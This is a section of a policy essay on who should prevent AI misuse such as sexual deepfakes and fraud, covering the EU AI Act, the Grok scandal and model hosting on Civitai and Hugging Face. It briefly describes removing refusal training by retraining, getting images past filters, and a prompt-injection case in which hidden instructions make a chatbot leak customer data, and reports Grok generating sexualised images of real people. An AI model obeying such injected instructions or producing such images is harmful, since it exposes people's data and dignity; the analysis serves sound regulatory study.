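### Steps before release and during use

A developer chooses its model's training data. An image generator that has never seen a sexual image is bad at producing one until somebody trains it further. After the main training, the developer can teach the model to refuse certain requests, or use "unlearning" methods to suppress an ability it already has. It can test a closed model by sending harmful requests and studying the results. To test an open-weight model, it also needs to retrain the model as an attacker would, because people who modify it will do the same. The developer can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group or a closed service, and fix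 the problems it finds before publishing the weights.

OpenAI combined several of these steps in 2022, when it released an image generator through a closed service. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company reported that it filtered sexual content from the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got some explicit images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used the generator on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

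The steps a deployer can take depend on its product. Besides checking who its customers are, the firm with the letter-writing app can offer templates for complaints and job applications instead of a blank page, and investigate an account that writes the same letter to 500 different names. The developer might see those 500 requests too, but they would be mixed with requests from all the app's other users, and it might not be able to tell that one person sent them.

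Either the developer or the deployer can filter requests and answers, so a law should specify which of them has to do it. Otherwise the developer may leave it to the deployer, as in the game-theoretic model that Laufer and colleagues studied.

Publishing the weights affects these steps differently.

| Step | Who can take it | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Developer | Still makes misuse harder, until somebody retrains the model |
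| Train the model to refuse, or suppress an ability | Developer | Modifiers can often undo it |
| Test the model | Developer, before release | Can inform the next model, but cannot change copies already downloaded |
| Release in stages | Developer | No longer possible for that model |
| Filter requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | An offender who runs a copy can switch the filter off |
| Check customers and limit functions | Deployer | Works in the deployer's own product, which an offender can avoid |

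Some researchers are trying to make suppressed abilities harder to restore. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images, though most current methods are fragile. For now, a developer's most important choices about an open-weight model are what data to train it on and whether to publish it.

### What the study of video deepfakes found

Kamachee and colleagues studied whether such choices affect the misuse of video generators, which in 2025 were becoming about as realistic and easy to use as image generators became in 2022.

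In October 2025, the researchers searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with over 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and found ten families of open-weight models. They then examined more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups for counts of how often people used each family for sexual content. Most offered no usable counts, so they settled on six Reddit forums, the hosting platform Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models.

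For each family, they divided its share of the search results for sexual content by its share of the results for ordinary content. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than in ordinary content. The family with the clearest pattern had 40% of the sexual results on Reddit but 16% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Together with one other family, it accounted for 86% of the sexual results there.

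The study names four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content. Only one has a ratio above 1 on all the measures (Reddit results, model listings and videos on Civitai), and the other three exceed 1 on a single measure each. The evidence that a few models dominate is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which ones are unusually prone to misuse.

The researchers also read the ten developers' technical reports and licences, and wrote to all ten. Only one replied.

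| Measure against sexual deepfakes | Developers that mentioned it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 2, one of them only by email |
| Safeguards added after training | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2, one of them only by email |
| Releasing in stages | 0 |
| A ban in the licence | 5 |

The most common measure, a licence, was also the weakest, because a developer can hardly enforce it against an anonymous person who has downloaded the model. None of the developers described testing a retrained version. Developers may have taken steps they didn't report, and the study covered only reports in English. But the gaps in reporting meant that Kamachee and colleagues could not directly compare safeguards with misuse among the video generators. The developer of the most prominent family reported filtering its data, but only in one sentence with no details.

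The researchers' best evidence on filtering comes from three generations of one company's image generator. The company trained the first on loosely filtered web data, removed adult images from the training data for the second, and appears to have included them again for the third. The researchers counted how many variants of each generation modifiers had uploaded to Civitai.

| Generation | Adult images in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per ordinary variant |
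|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2022 | Included | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Second, late 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| Third, 2023 | Apparently included | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The number of sexual variants fell about 200-fold between the first generation and the second. But judging by the ratios in the last column, the number of ordinary variants also fell about 80-fold, from roughly 76,000 to 930. People mostly abandoned the second generation. Filtering may be one reason, since users complained on Reddit that the model was useless for sexual content, but they also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' preferences may have contributed.

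This is some evidence that filtering makes a model less useful for abuse, which neither incident records nor companies' threat reports could provide. It doesn't show that there were fewer victims, because the first generation remained available. The company's apparent return to unfiltered data also suggests that a developer who filters alone may lose users to those who don't, which is a reason to impose the duty on all developers at once.

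Kamachee and colleagues argue that new safeguards are useful even while older models without them are still in circulation, because extra effort deters many people, though determined offenders may get around it. They cite research in which removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, and note that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. The argument is convincing for a teenager acting on impulse but less so for organised offenders, and one person with an old model can still do great harm to a victim.

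### What a count of 29,000 models means

A revised version of the study includes a May 2026 search of Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that people often use in the names of models meant for sexual abuse imagery. The search found over 29,000 models.

Several of the words are ordinary and could also describe a model for making pictures of adults who don't exist. The researchers caution that a word in a model's name doesn't clearly show what the model is for. A model whose name contains two of the words may also appear in two searches. But the searches miss models with innocent or coded names. They also left out two other platforms, one because it moderates such content and one because it doesn't display counts. The true number could be higher or lower than 29,000.

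The study's figures for sexual content in general have a similar problem. Searching for the abuse material itself would have been unethical and often illegal, so the researchers assumed that models popular for sexual content are also popular for sexual content made without consent. A count of models also doesn't measure how many people downloaded each one or how many victims those people depicted.

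A regulator could improve on the count of 29,000 models with fairly little effort. Suppose reviewers read the descriptions of a random sample of 200 and judged that 60 of those models were meant for abuse. The estimated total would be 30% of 29,000, or 8,700, with a margin of error of about 1,900. Until someone does this, the count is a good reason to require platforms to keep records and measure the problem, but a poor basis for judging any particular developer.

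### What the EU AI Act asks of each role

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build from them. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to document how they trained and tested the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

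Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. Providers must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Article 53 is thus mainly about evidence, while Article 55 requires prevention but applies to few models. Image and video generators trained with far less computing than the threshold can still produce convincing deepfakes.

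Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets most deployer duties, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider.

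The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added a ban on certain sexual content.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes and CSAM (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
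| Roles and deployers' duties for high-risk uses such as hiring (Articles 25 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

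Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, criticise the Act because it pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. They contrast it with the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, which requires extensive measures against misuse. Their article is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but the criticism also applies to the letter-writing app.

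In the Act's terms, the firm behind the app is the provider of a system, and a gang that uses the app for fraud is the deployer. Writing letters isn't a high-risk use, so neither has duties under Article 26 or the matching rules for providers. The Act can affect the fraud mostly through the model's developer, if the model poses systemic risk. Even then, letters to pensioners don't fit well under any of the four dangers the code concentrates on, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

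There is a case for this restraint, since fraud is already a crime and identity checks would burden many honest users. But the Act doesn't even require such apps to record complaints about fraud.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on these duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of the changed system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and share information. It doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

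Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Their duties as provider then cover only the modification.

This threshold does not cover the modifiers who matter most for misuse. The computing needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the developer used 15 trillion words and word fragments, a modifier would have to train the model on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Someone who trained it on 10 million to remove its refusals would use one 500,000th of that. The threshold is reasonable for deciding who should write documentation about a largely new model, but the amount of computing a modifier uses is not a measure of how dangerous the result is.

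### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 divides duties for one kind of misuse much more directly. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented.

A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for making such material. It also breaks the rule if three things are true of a system meant for other purposes:

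1. The system's design makes such material a reasonably foreseeable result that users can reproduce.
2. They can get this result without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material, so accidentally generating such an image, or using a poorly protected system for something lawful, is not a breach. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

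Euronews (2026) described the provisional deal in May as requiring permanent safety blocks and making developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to make non-consensual nudes. Under the less strict final wording, one successful misuse doesn't prove a breach if the safeguards were reasonable and matched the state of the art. Kamachee and colleagues note a similar test in a 2025 Arkansas law, which lets the state's Attorney General sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if the generator had no reasonable safeguards.

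This division suits what each party can do, and the provider's part doesn't depend on proof that a particular person suffered harm. It is less clear how the ban applies to open-weight models. The Act treats a model as only one component of an AI system, which also needs something like a user interface, so a developer that publishes only the weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market. A modifier who uploads a small add-on for sexual content could argue the same. Courts will also have to decide whether installing a ready-made add-on, which takes a user a few minutes, counts as significant technical modification. If it does, the developer of the original model could escape the ban even when thousands of such add-ons are available.

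The ban on use also leaves out many offenders, because the Act doesn't count private users as deployers. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't break the ban, though he may well be committing a crime under national law.

### What contracts can divide

Companies in the supply chain also divide tasks among themselves by contract. A developer may let the letter-writing firm use its model only if the firm bans fraud, checks its customers and helps with investigations. *AI and accountability* (2025), which the law firm A&O Shearman wrote for its business clients, calls companies that build on someone else's model the "squeezed middle". Such a company's customers want guarantees about privacy or copyright, but the developer may refuse to give the company matching guarantees or even enough information to answer the customers' questions.

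Article 25 will help a little in high-risk cases by requiring providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published a more detailed division of tasks. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. The framework's main principle is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component, even if others do or support the work.

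In CoSAI's worked example, an attacker hides instructions in text that a company's chatbot reads, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data. The model's provider is responsible for how easily such instructions fool the model and for documenting that weakness. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping different customers' systems apart. The application's developer is responsible for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the company using it is responsible for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may see. Making each party responsible for a different control against the same attack is a sensible way to stop companies from blaming each other while leaving room for overlapping protection.

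CoSAI doesn't apply its principle consistently. Under its framework, the agent's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the most autonomous agents. The model's provider is also accountable for fine-tuning, while the application's developer does the work. That is reasonable when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, but an open-weight developer may not know that someone is fine-tuning its model. The framework mainly helps businesses protect their own systems. CoSAI expects users to follow the rules and report problems, but fraudsters won't do that.

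Neither a contract nor a voluntary framework can determine what a company owes outsiders. A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. Even if the developer and the letter-writing firm agree that the firm will bear all losses from fraud, a defrauded pensioner can still sue the developer where the law gives her a claim. But she usually can't enforce the firm's promise to check its customers, because the firm made that promise to the developer.

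Such an agreement does affect who ultimately pays. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the pensioner €20,000. The developer can demand the money from the firm, but if the firm is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. This gives developers a reason to choose their customers carefully. But the agreement doesn't help the pensioner if no law makes either company liable. The companies can also drop the promise to check customers whenever both find it inconvenient. Lawmakers who want that check to happen should require it directly.

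### Grok: one group in every role

The Grok scandal involved hardly any of these contractual or technical divisions. Elon Musk's company xAI trained the chatbot Grok, and the same group owned X, the social network where people used Grok and shared the pictures it produced. The group was the developer, the deployer and the host of both the model and the pictures.

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough, and that the people depicted included politicians, celebrities and reportedly minors. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* on 7 January that Grok was still producing such images. According to an analysis cited by Kamachee and colleagues, Grok made 7,751 sexualised images in an hour at its peak. X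 restricted some of these images after the outcry, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

The evidence was unusually good because many of the requests and Grok's replies were public, so outsiders could collect the images without the company's logs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, from research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. There had also been warnings in 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would remove women's clothes on request and the anti-violence organisation RAINN predicted that Grok's "spicy" video setting would lead to sexual abuse.

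According to Vergnolle's opinion piece, which is based on a forthcoming study, internal documents suggested that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. The article also reports that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". Plaintiffs have also accused the company of training Grok on CSAM and omitting standard safeguards, but these are still allegations.

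Past usage was a much poorer guide to the danger. When Kamachee and colleagues examined Grok's video generator in November 2025, its ratio of sexual to ordinary content was 0.58, well below that of the leading open-weight family. The scandal began about a month later with a different feature, image editing. A regulator relying on that ratio might have considered Grok a low priority.

Three of the four questions about an actor's part in misuse had clear answers. The misuse passed through the group's own service, the group could have known about it, and it could have changed the model, blocked requests, closed accounts or deleted posts. On the fourth question, these steps would very probably have reduced the harm. Some users would have turned to other tools, but Grok made the images very easy to produce and often posted them where the victim's acquaintances could see them.

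If the same images had come from an open-weight model, one company might have trained it and someone using a pseudonym might have adapted it to produce nudity. A platform might then have distributed the adapted version, a small app might have sold access to it, and a user could have posted the results on a network unconnected to any of them. Each could have blamed another, and some might have been impossible to identify. With Grok, a regulator didn't need to decide how to divide responsibility for prevention between the developer and the deployer, because an order to the group would cover both.

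Even so, the group's structure caused one dispute about responsibility. X left Grok out of its risk reports, and Vergnolle had to examine the companies' legal and technical ties to argue that it should have been included. Vergnolle identified three variants of Grok and concluded that each was either part of X's service or related closely enough that X should have assessed it. Companies could avoid much of this kind of dispute by reporting on every AI tool that users can reach from inside a platform, whichever subsidiary runs it.

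The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was still unfinished on 3 December 2026, almost a year after the scandal began. In March, *Le Monde* reported that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reported in May that the outrage also helped produce the EU's new ban. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously. The ban does fill a gap, since it also applies to small nudity apps that are not part of any very large platform, but for Grok, slow enforcement seems the bigger problem.

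The 2026 amendments also gave the Commission power under the AI Act to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms. Its assessment of such a system is supposed to start with the platform's own risk reports, and X had left Grok out of such reports. The Commission can still investigate on its own initiative, and it will have to whenever a platform's reports omit the system that most needs checking.

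## What can be asked of model hosting platforms and cloud providers?

The group behind Grok hosted the model itself. More often, another company stores the model or supplies the computers that run it, and what that company can fairly be asked to do depends on which role it has.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

A moderator can usually tell what is wrong with a picture by looking at it, but can learn almost nothing by looking at a model, which is a file of numbers. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) attribute this difficulty to the fact that a model can contain content and is also a tool with many uses.

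A model contains content if it has memorised some of its training data. One open language model can reproduce at least 1% of its training text. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt brings out an illegal picture, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed file of that picture. A model can also piece together something that never appeared in its training data, such as a nude picture of a woman who posted only holiday photos. The platform can't easily predict this, and it seldom has the training data. UK law on child abuse images already covers data that someone can convert into a realistic fake photograph, as well as pictures themselves. Gorwa and Veale think this law would cover some generative models.

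A platform can judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to check because the platform can read the model's title and description, but uploaders soon learn to write innocent ones. Most evidence of actual misuse is outside the platform. A rule based on potential misuse would cover nearly every general-purpose image generator.

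In 2022, a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a message board popular with the far right, used it to post over 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but removing the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked it completely.

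Hugging Face now has a policy on the models it hosts, but it is still unclear which ones the policy prohibits. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the platform had more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised missing safeguards. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computers, but the ban may not cover a model that has merely stopped refusing requests. In October the company removed a model that its maker marketed for offensive hacking. Others with similar descriptions were still on the platform in November, and the company did not explain why it had treated them differently.

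### Licences, gates, scans and notices

Many developers publish models under licences that forbid certain uses, and Hugging Face's policy lets it remove models that violate their licences. This gives the platform grounds to act, but also a great deal of discretion. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company took down models that made the Chinese president sing, in one case because the licence of an underlying program prohibited political uses. Similar models of President Biden stayed up.

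Hugging Face also lets uploaders require users to accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading a model. A university could use this to keep track of who has a risky research model. But the requirement is optional, and an uploader who wants a nudity model to spread will not turn it on. Even when it is on, anyone who downloads the file can pass it on to others.

Platforms can scan uploads in several ways. Searching names and descriptions takes few resources, but a misspelling can easily defeat it. It can also give misleading results. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found four developers who had filled their models' descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly so that strict platforms would automatically remove stolen copies. Platforms can also compare each file's hash with those of known files, which finds exact copies very reliably but misses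 slightly altered ones. Running the model and examining its outputs is the most informative method, but it takes the most resources and reveals only what the tester thinks to ask for.

The last method is to wait for a complaint and then remove the file. This works better for pictures than for models. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can report it, but she may never learn that somebody has published a model for making more.

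### What "Deepfakes on Demand" found

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared what two platforms prohibited with what they hosted. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Nearly all seemed meant for making realistic pictures of a particular person. Most were small add-ons to a general image generator. Someone with a powerful home computer could train such an add-on in about 15 minutes, using as few as 20 photographs.

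The researchers then manually reviewed the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular families of image generators from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 were for making pictures of identifiable people, 96% of them women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai mostly depicted actresses and female musicians, but the wider collection included a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

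A separate study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), gives a similar total. It estimated that about 15% of Civitai's 221,304 add-ons imitated real people, which would be about 33,000.

It is harder to tell what people made with these models. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and one download could lead to many pictures or none. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Those tags probably understate the sexual use, since Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people and an accurate tag would have drawn attention.

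Civitai's ban covered the pictures on its site but not the models, so an uploader could offer a model of an actress as long as the sample pictures were decent. Hugging Face's policy prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Hawkins and colleagues took this to cover models of real people, but such models were still available, and none of the descriptions they read mentioned consent. They concluded that Hugging Face probably acted only on complaints.

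Civitai was much better at keeping out models of children. The researchers found none for making realistic pictures of minors, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. So it could enforce a rule on models when it chose to. A rule against celebrity models might also have been easier to enforce than the number of models suggests, because one account had uploaded 975 of them.

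### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. It cited new laws in the United States and Europe and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai needed the payment processors to collect its money, though they neither made nor hosted any model.

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before models of real people disappeared from the site, and some users used it to copy them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people organised the copying in a chat group and shared software for moving models in batches. They gave the copies generic names on Hugging Face, so a search for a celebrity found nothing, and built a separate index that linked the old names to the new files. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's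 questions. Unlike Hawkins and colleagues, the reporter saw nothing in the company's policy that explicitly banned models of real people.

A duty on one platform therefore doesn't remove every copy, but it still has some use. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models, so the 5,000 copies amount to at most a tenth of what it deleted, though more may exist elsewhere. People could no longer come across the models on a popular site with sample pictures and a download button. They had to know that an archive existed and how to use it.

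The reporter found the copies using two researchers' list of the deleted models and their hashes. Hugging Face could easily have done the same if Civitai had sent it the list. If a law had required platforms to share the hashes of models they remove and to check uploads against the shared list, they would have caught these copies without anyone having to judge 5,000 models again. Modifiers would respond by altering files slightly to change their hashes. Mistakes would also spread from one platform to all the others. Two of the copied models depicted Vladimir Putin, for example, and people might well want to use those for satire. Each entry on the list should therefore state the reason for removal, and uploaders should be able to appeal.

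### What "Monet" measured

In a study published in September 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin searched eight platforms for 99 keywords taken from the platforms' own rules and had a language model read the descriptions of the results. They found 23,947 image models that advertised a harmful use, uploaded between October 2022 and May 2026.

That number includes a lot of lawful pornography, because Wang and colleagues call a use harmful if at least one of seven platforms prohibits or restricts it. Sexualised poses are the largest group, and only three of the seven platforms restrict them. The study also counts versions and copies of the same model separately, and about one in eight of its labels was wrong when checked against human judgement. But the search missed models with innocent descriptions, which lowers the count.

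| What the description advertises | Models | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses | 17,499 | 73% |
| Explicit sexual content | 9,623 | 40% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 | 38% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 5% |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 4% |

A model can appear in several rows. The figure for real people is probably low both because of Civitai's ban and because the copies have disguised names.

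The study's most useful findings are about how models are copied between platforms. Platforms had themselves imported 41% of the models from other platforms. One archive site with no published content policy listed 8,318 of them, and 997 of those (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai. The archive mostly links to files that other companies store. The researchers traced 3,820 of the files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded them in 942 collections. Four fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, so moderators could not have judged them by their descriptions. Still, staff could review 424 accounts by hand.

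Civitai tightened its general content rules in April 2025, a month before it banned content depicting real people. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on the archive. People seem to have made copies without leaving Civitai, although Wang and colleagues call this a migration. Civitai gained almost as many new harmful models in May (446) as in April (451).

The team also compared 170 of the specialised models with the 18 general models that modifiers had built them from. A separate AI model rated the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On the kind of content the specialised models were advertised for, they averaged 3.42 and the general models 3.07. For much of this material, a user who loses a specialised model can therefore use a general one that is nearly as harmful. This is less true of pictures of a particular private person, because a general model was probably not trained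 on pictures of them, and the ratings did not measure likeness. Removing models of real people should therefore prevent more harm per model than removing the rest.

### When the platform also runs the model

Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million Spaces, which are small apps that visitors can use in a browser, and it also supplies the computers that run many of them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop held with the hosting platform GitHub, points out that a host that runs models can monitor how they are used, much as an app's developer can.

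In practice there was little monitoring. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces. About 3% checked the pictures they produced, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers also asked nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did.

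The researchers then set up a few image-editing Spaces of their own, which nobody had advertised for sexual use. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded photo, nearly always a woman. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor.

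Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because their own Space looked ordinary. But the figure could also be too high, because one person who kept rewording a request after each error would count many times. They could not correct for this because, to protect privacy, they recorded nothing that identified users. The experiment shows that the demand exists and that the host of a Space could detect it, but it does not show how many people are involved.

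Two days after the report appeared, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Among other things, she asked what the platform, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service each do to prevent misuse. Her letter cites press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it was technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

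A single filter may not work on every Space, since each runs different code, but Hugging Face could test the apps instead of monitoring their users. In August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically found Spaces able to make non-consensual intimate images. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, explain that the test must check whether the person in the original photo is still recognisable, because explicit output alone may be lawful and consensual. A regulator would need to know how many harmless apps such tests flag before a law required them. Meanwhile, Hugging Face could require a standard filter on its most popular image-editing apps and stop providing computing power to those without one.

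### What the law asks of platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal material its users store if it doesn't know about the material, or if it removes or blocks the material quickly after finding out. A precise notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store or to look for illegal activity.

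These rules are easier to apply to pictures than to models. A platform can easily assess a notice that points to a fake nude, but a notice that a model could produce one may require the platform to test the model and then decide whether that ability makes the model file illegal. The AI Act's new ban on systems for sexual deepfakes should help with apps, because a notice about an app made for undressing people in pictures should now be enough to oblige the platform to act. It is less clear whether the liability shield covers a picture made on the platform's own computers, since the shield protects platforms that store information supplied by users.

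Article 8 of the Digital Services Act would probably prevent an EU country from requiring platforms to inspect every upload for every kind of misuse. A duty to block known files is more likely to be allowed. In 2019 the EU's highest court held, under an earlier law that also prohibited general monitoring duties, that a national court could order Facebook to remove identical copies of a post the national court had found illegal.

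The most demanding rules in the Digital Services Act, including yearly risk assessments, apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. User counts are a poor measure of a model hosting platform's importance because, as they note, a few thousand people who download a model can affect far more people who never visit the platform.

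France has tried to use the existing rules anyway. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that after the AI Forensics study, the country's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives victims a faster remedy. Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly offer a forum for users' content have had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows or someone acting for them. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law covers AI-generated pictures, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. But the rule applies to a "visual depiction", so a victim could have a sample picture removed from a model's page while the model itself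 stayed available. Prosecutors can go further against sites devoted to abuse. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the department seized several sites that published forged nudes, but these were also sites for pictures rather than models.

Australia regulates the distribution of models directly. An industry standard in force since December 2024 applies to "model distribution platforms" and covers child sexual exploitation, terrorist material and some other extreme content, though not most sexual deepfakes of adults. A platform must have terms that bind the people who upload models, and must enforce them. In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. The new terms required uploaders to take steps against the use of their models for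 child abuse or terrorist material, and the company risked fines of up to A$49.5 million if it ignored breaches it knew about. The regulator can hold the platform to its own terms without having to find whoever anonymously modified a model. Enforcement is again limited by what the platform knows, since a company that never looks for breaches will learn of few.

### How far a platform's duties should go

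There is now much more evidence about platforms than about most deployers. Models made for sexual deepfakes were distributed through Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai could have known this from its own tags, and Hugging Face from hashes or a quick check of which accounts were uploading thousands of nameless files. Both could remove files and close accounts. The studies only partly answer whether removal reduces harm, because they count files, downloads and requests but not victims.

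Under the graded scheme proposed earlier, that evidence is enough to justify targeted steps. A platform could be required to block exact copies of models that others have removed for stated reasons, review accounts that upload them in bulk, and take down models that imitate private individuals without their consent. None of this is very expensive, even for a volunteer running a small site. Requiring platforms to screen every upload for every possible misuse would need better evidence. It is fair to ask more of a platform when apps run on its own computers, because it can stop the picture from being made there.

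### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer uses, where the customer connects from and whose card is charged. It can often guess from the number and type of chips that a customer is training a large model. It usually can't see the requests sent to a model or the model's answers, because customers control their own software and often encrypt their data. Contracts and privacy law also limit what the provider may inspect.

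A cloud company that runs a model for its customers and sells access by the request can see those requests, as the developer of a closed model can. It should therefore have similar duties for that service.

Very little evidence links particular cloud providers to misuse. One of the few documented cases involves Civitai, whose site let visitors generate pictures. Civitai passed their prompts to another company, OctoML, which made the pictures on computers it rented from Amazon. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML's executives said some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML therefore knew of misuse on the machines it rented, but the report gives no sign that Amazon did. Amazon could have cut OctoML off, but that would have cut off all of OctoML's other customers too. OctoML handled the prompts and was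 far better placed to act.

In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft said that a group had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, sold access to others and helped them make harmful images, including sexual ones of celebrities. Because Microsoft was running the models, it could investigate the abuse in a way that a company that only rents out machines could not.

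### Should cloud providers check their customers?

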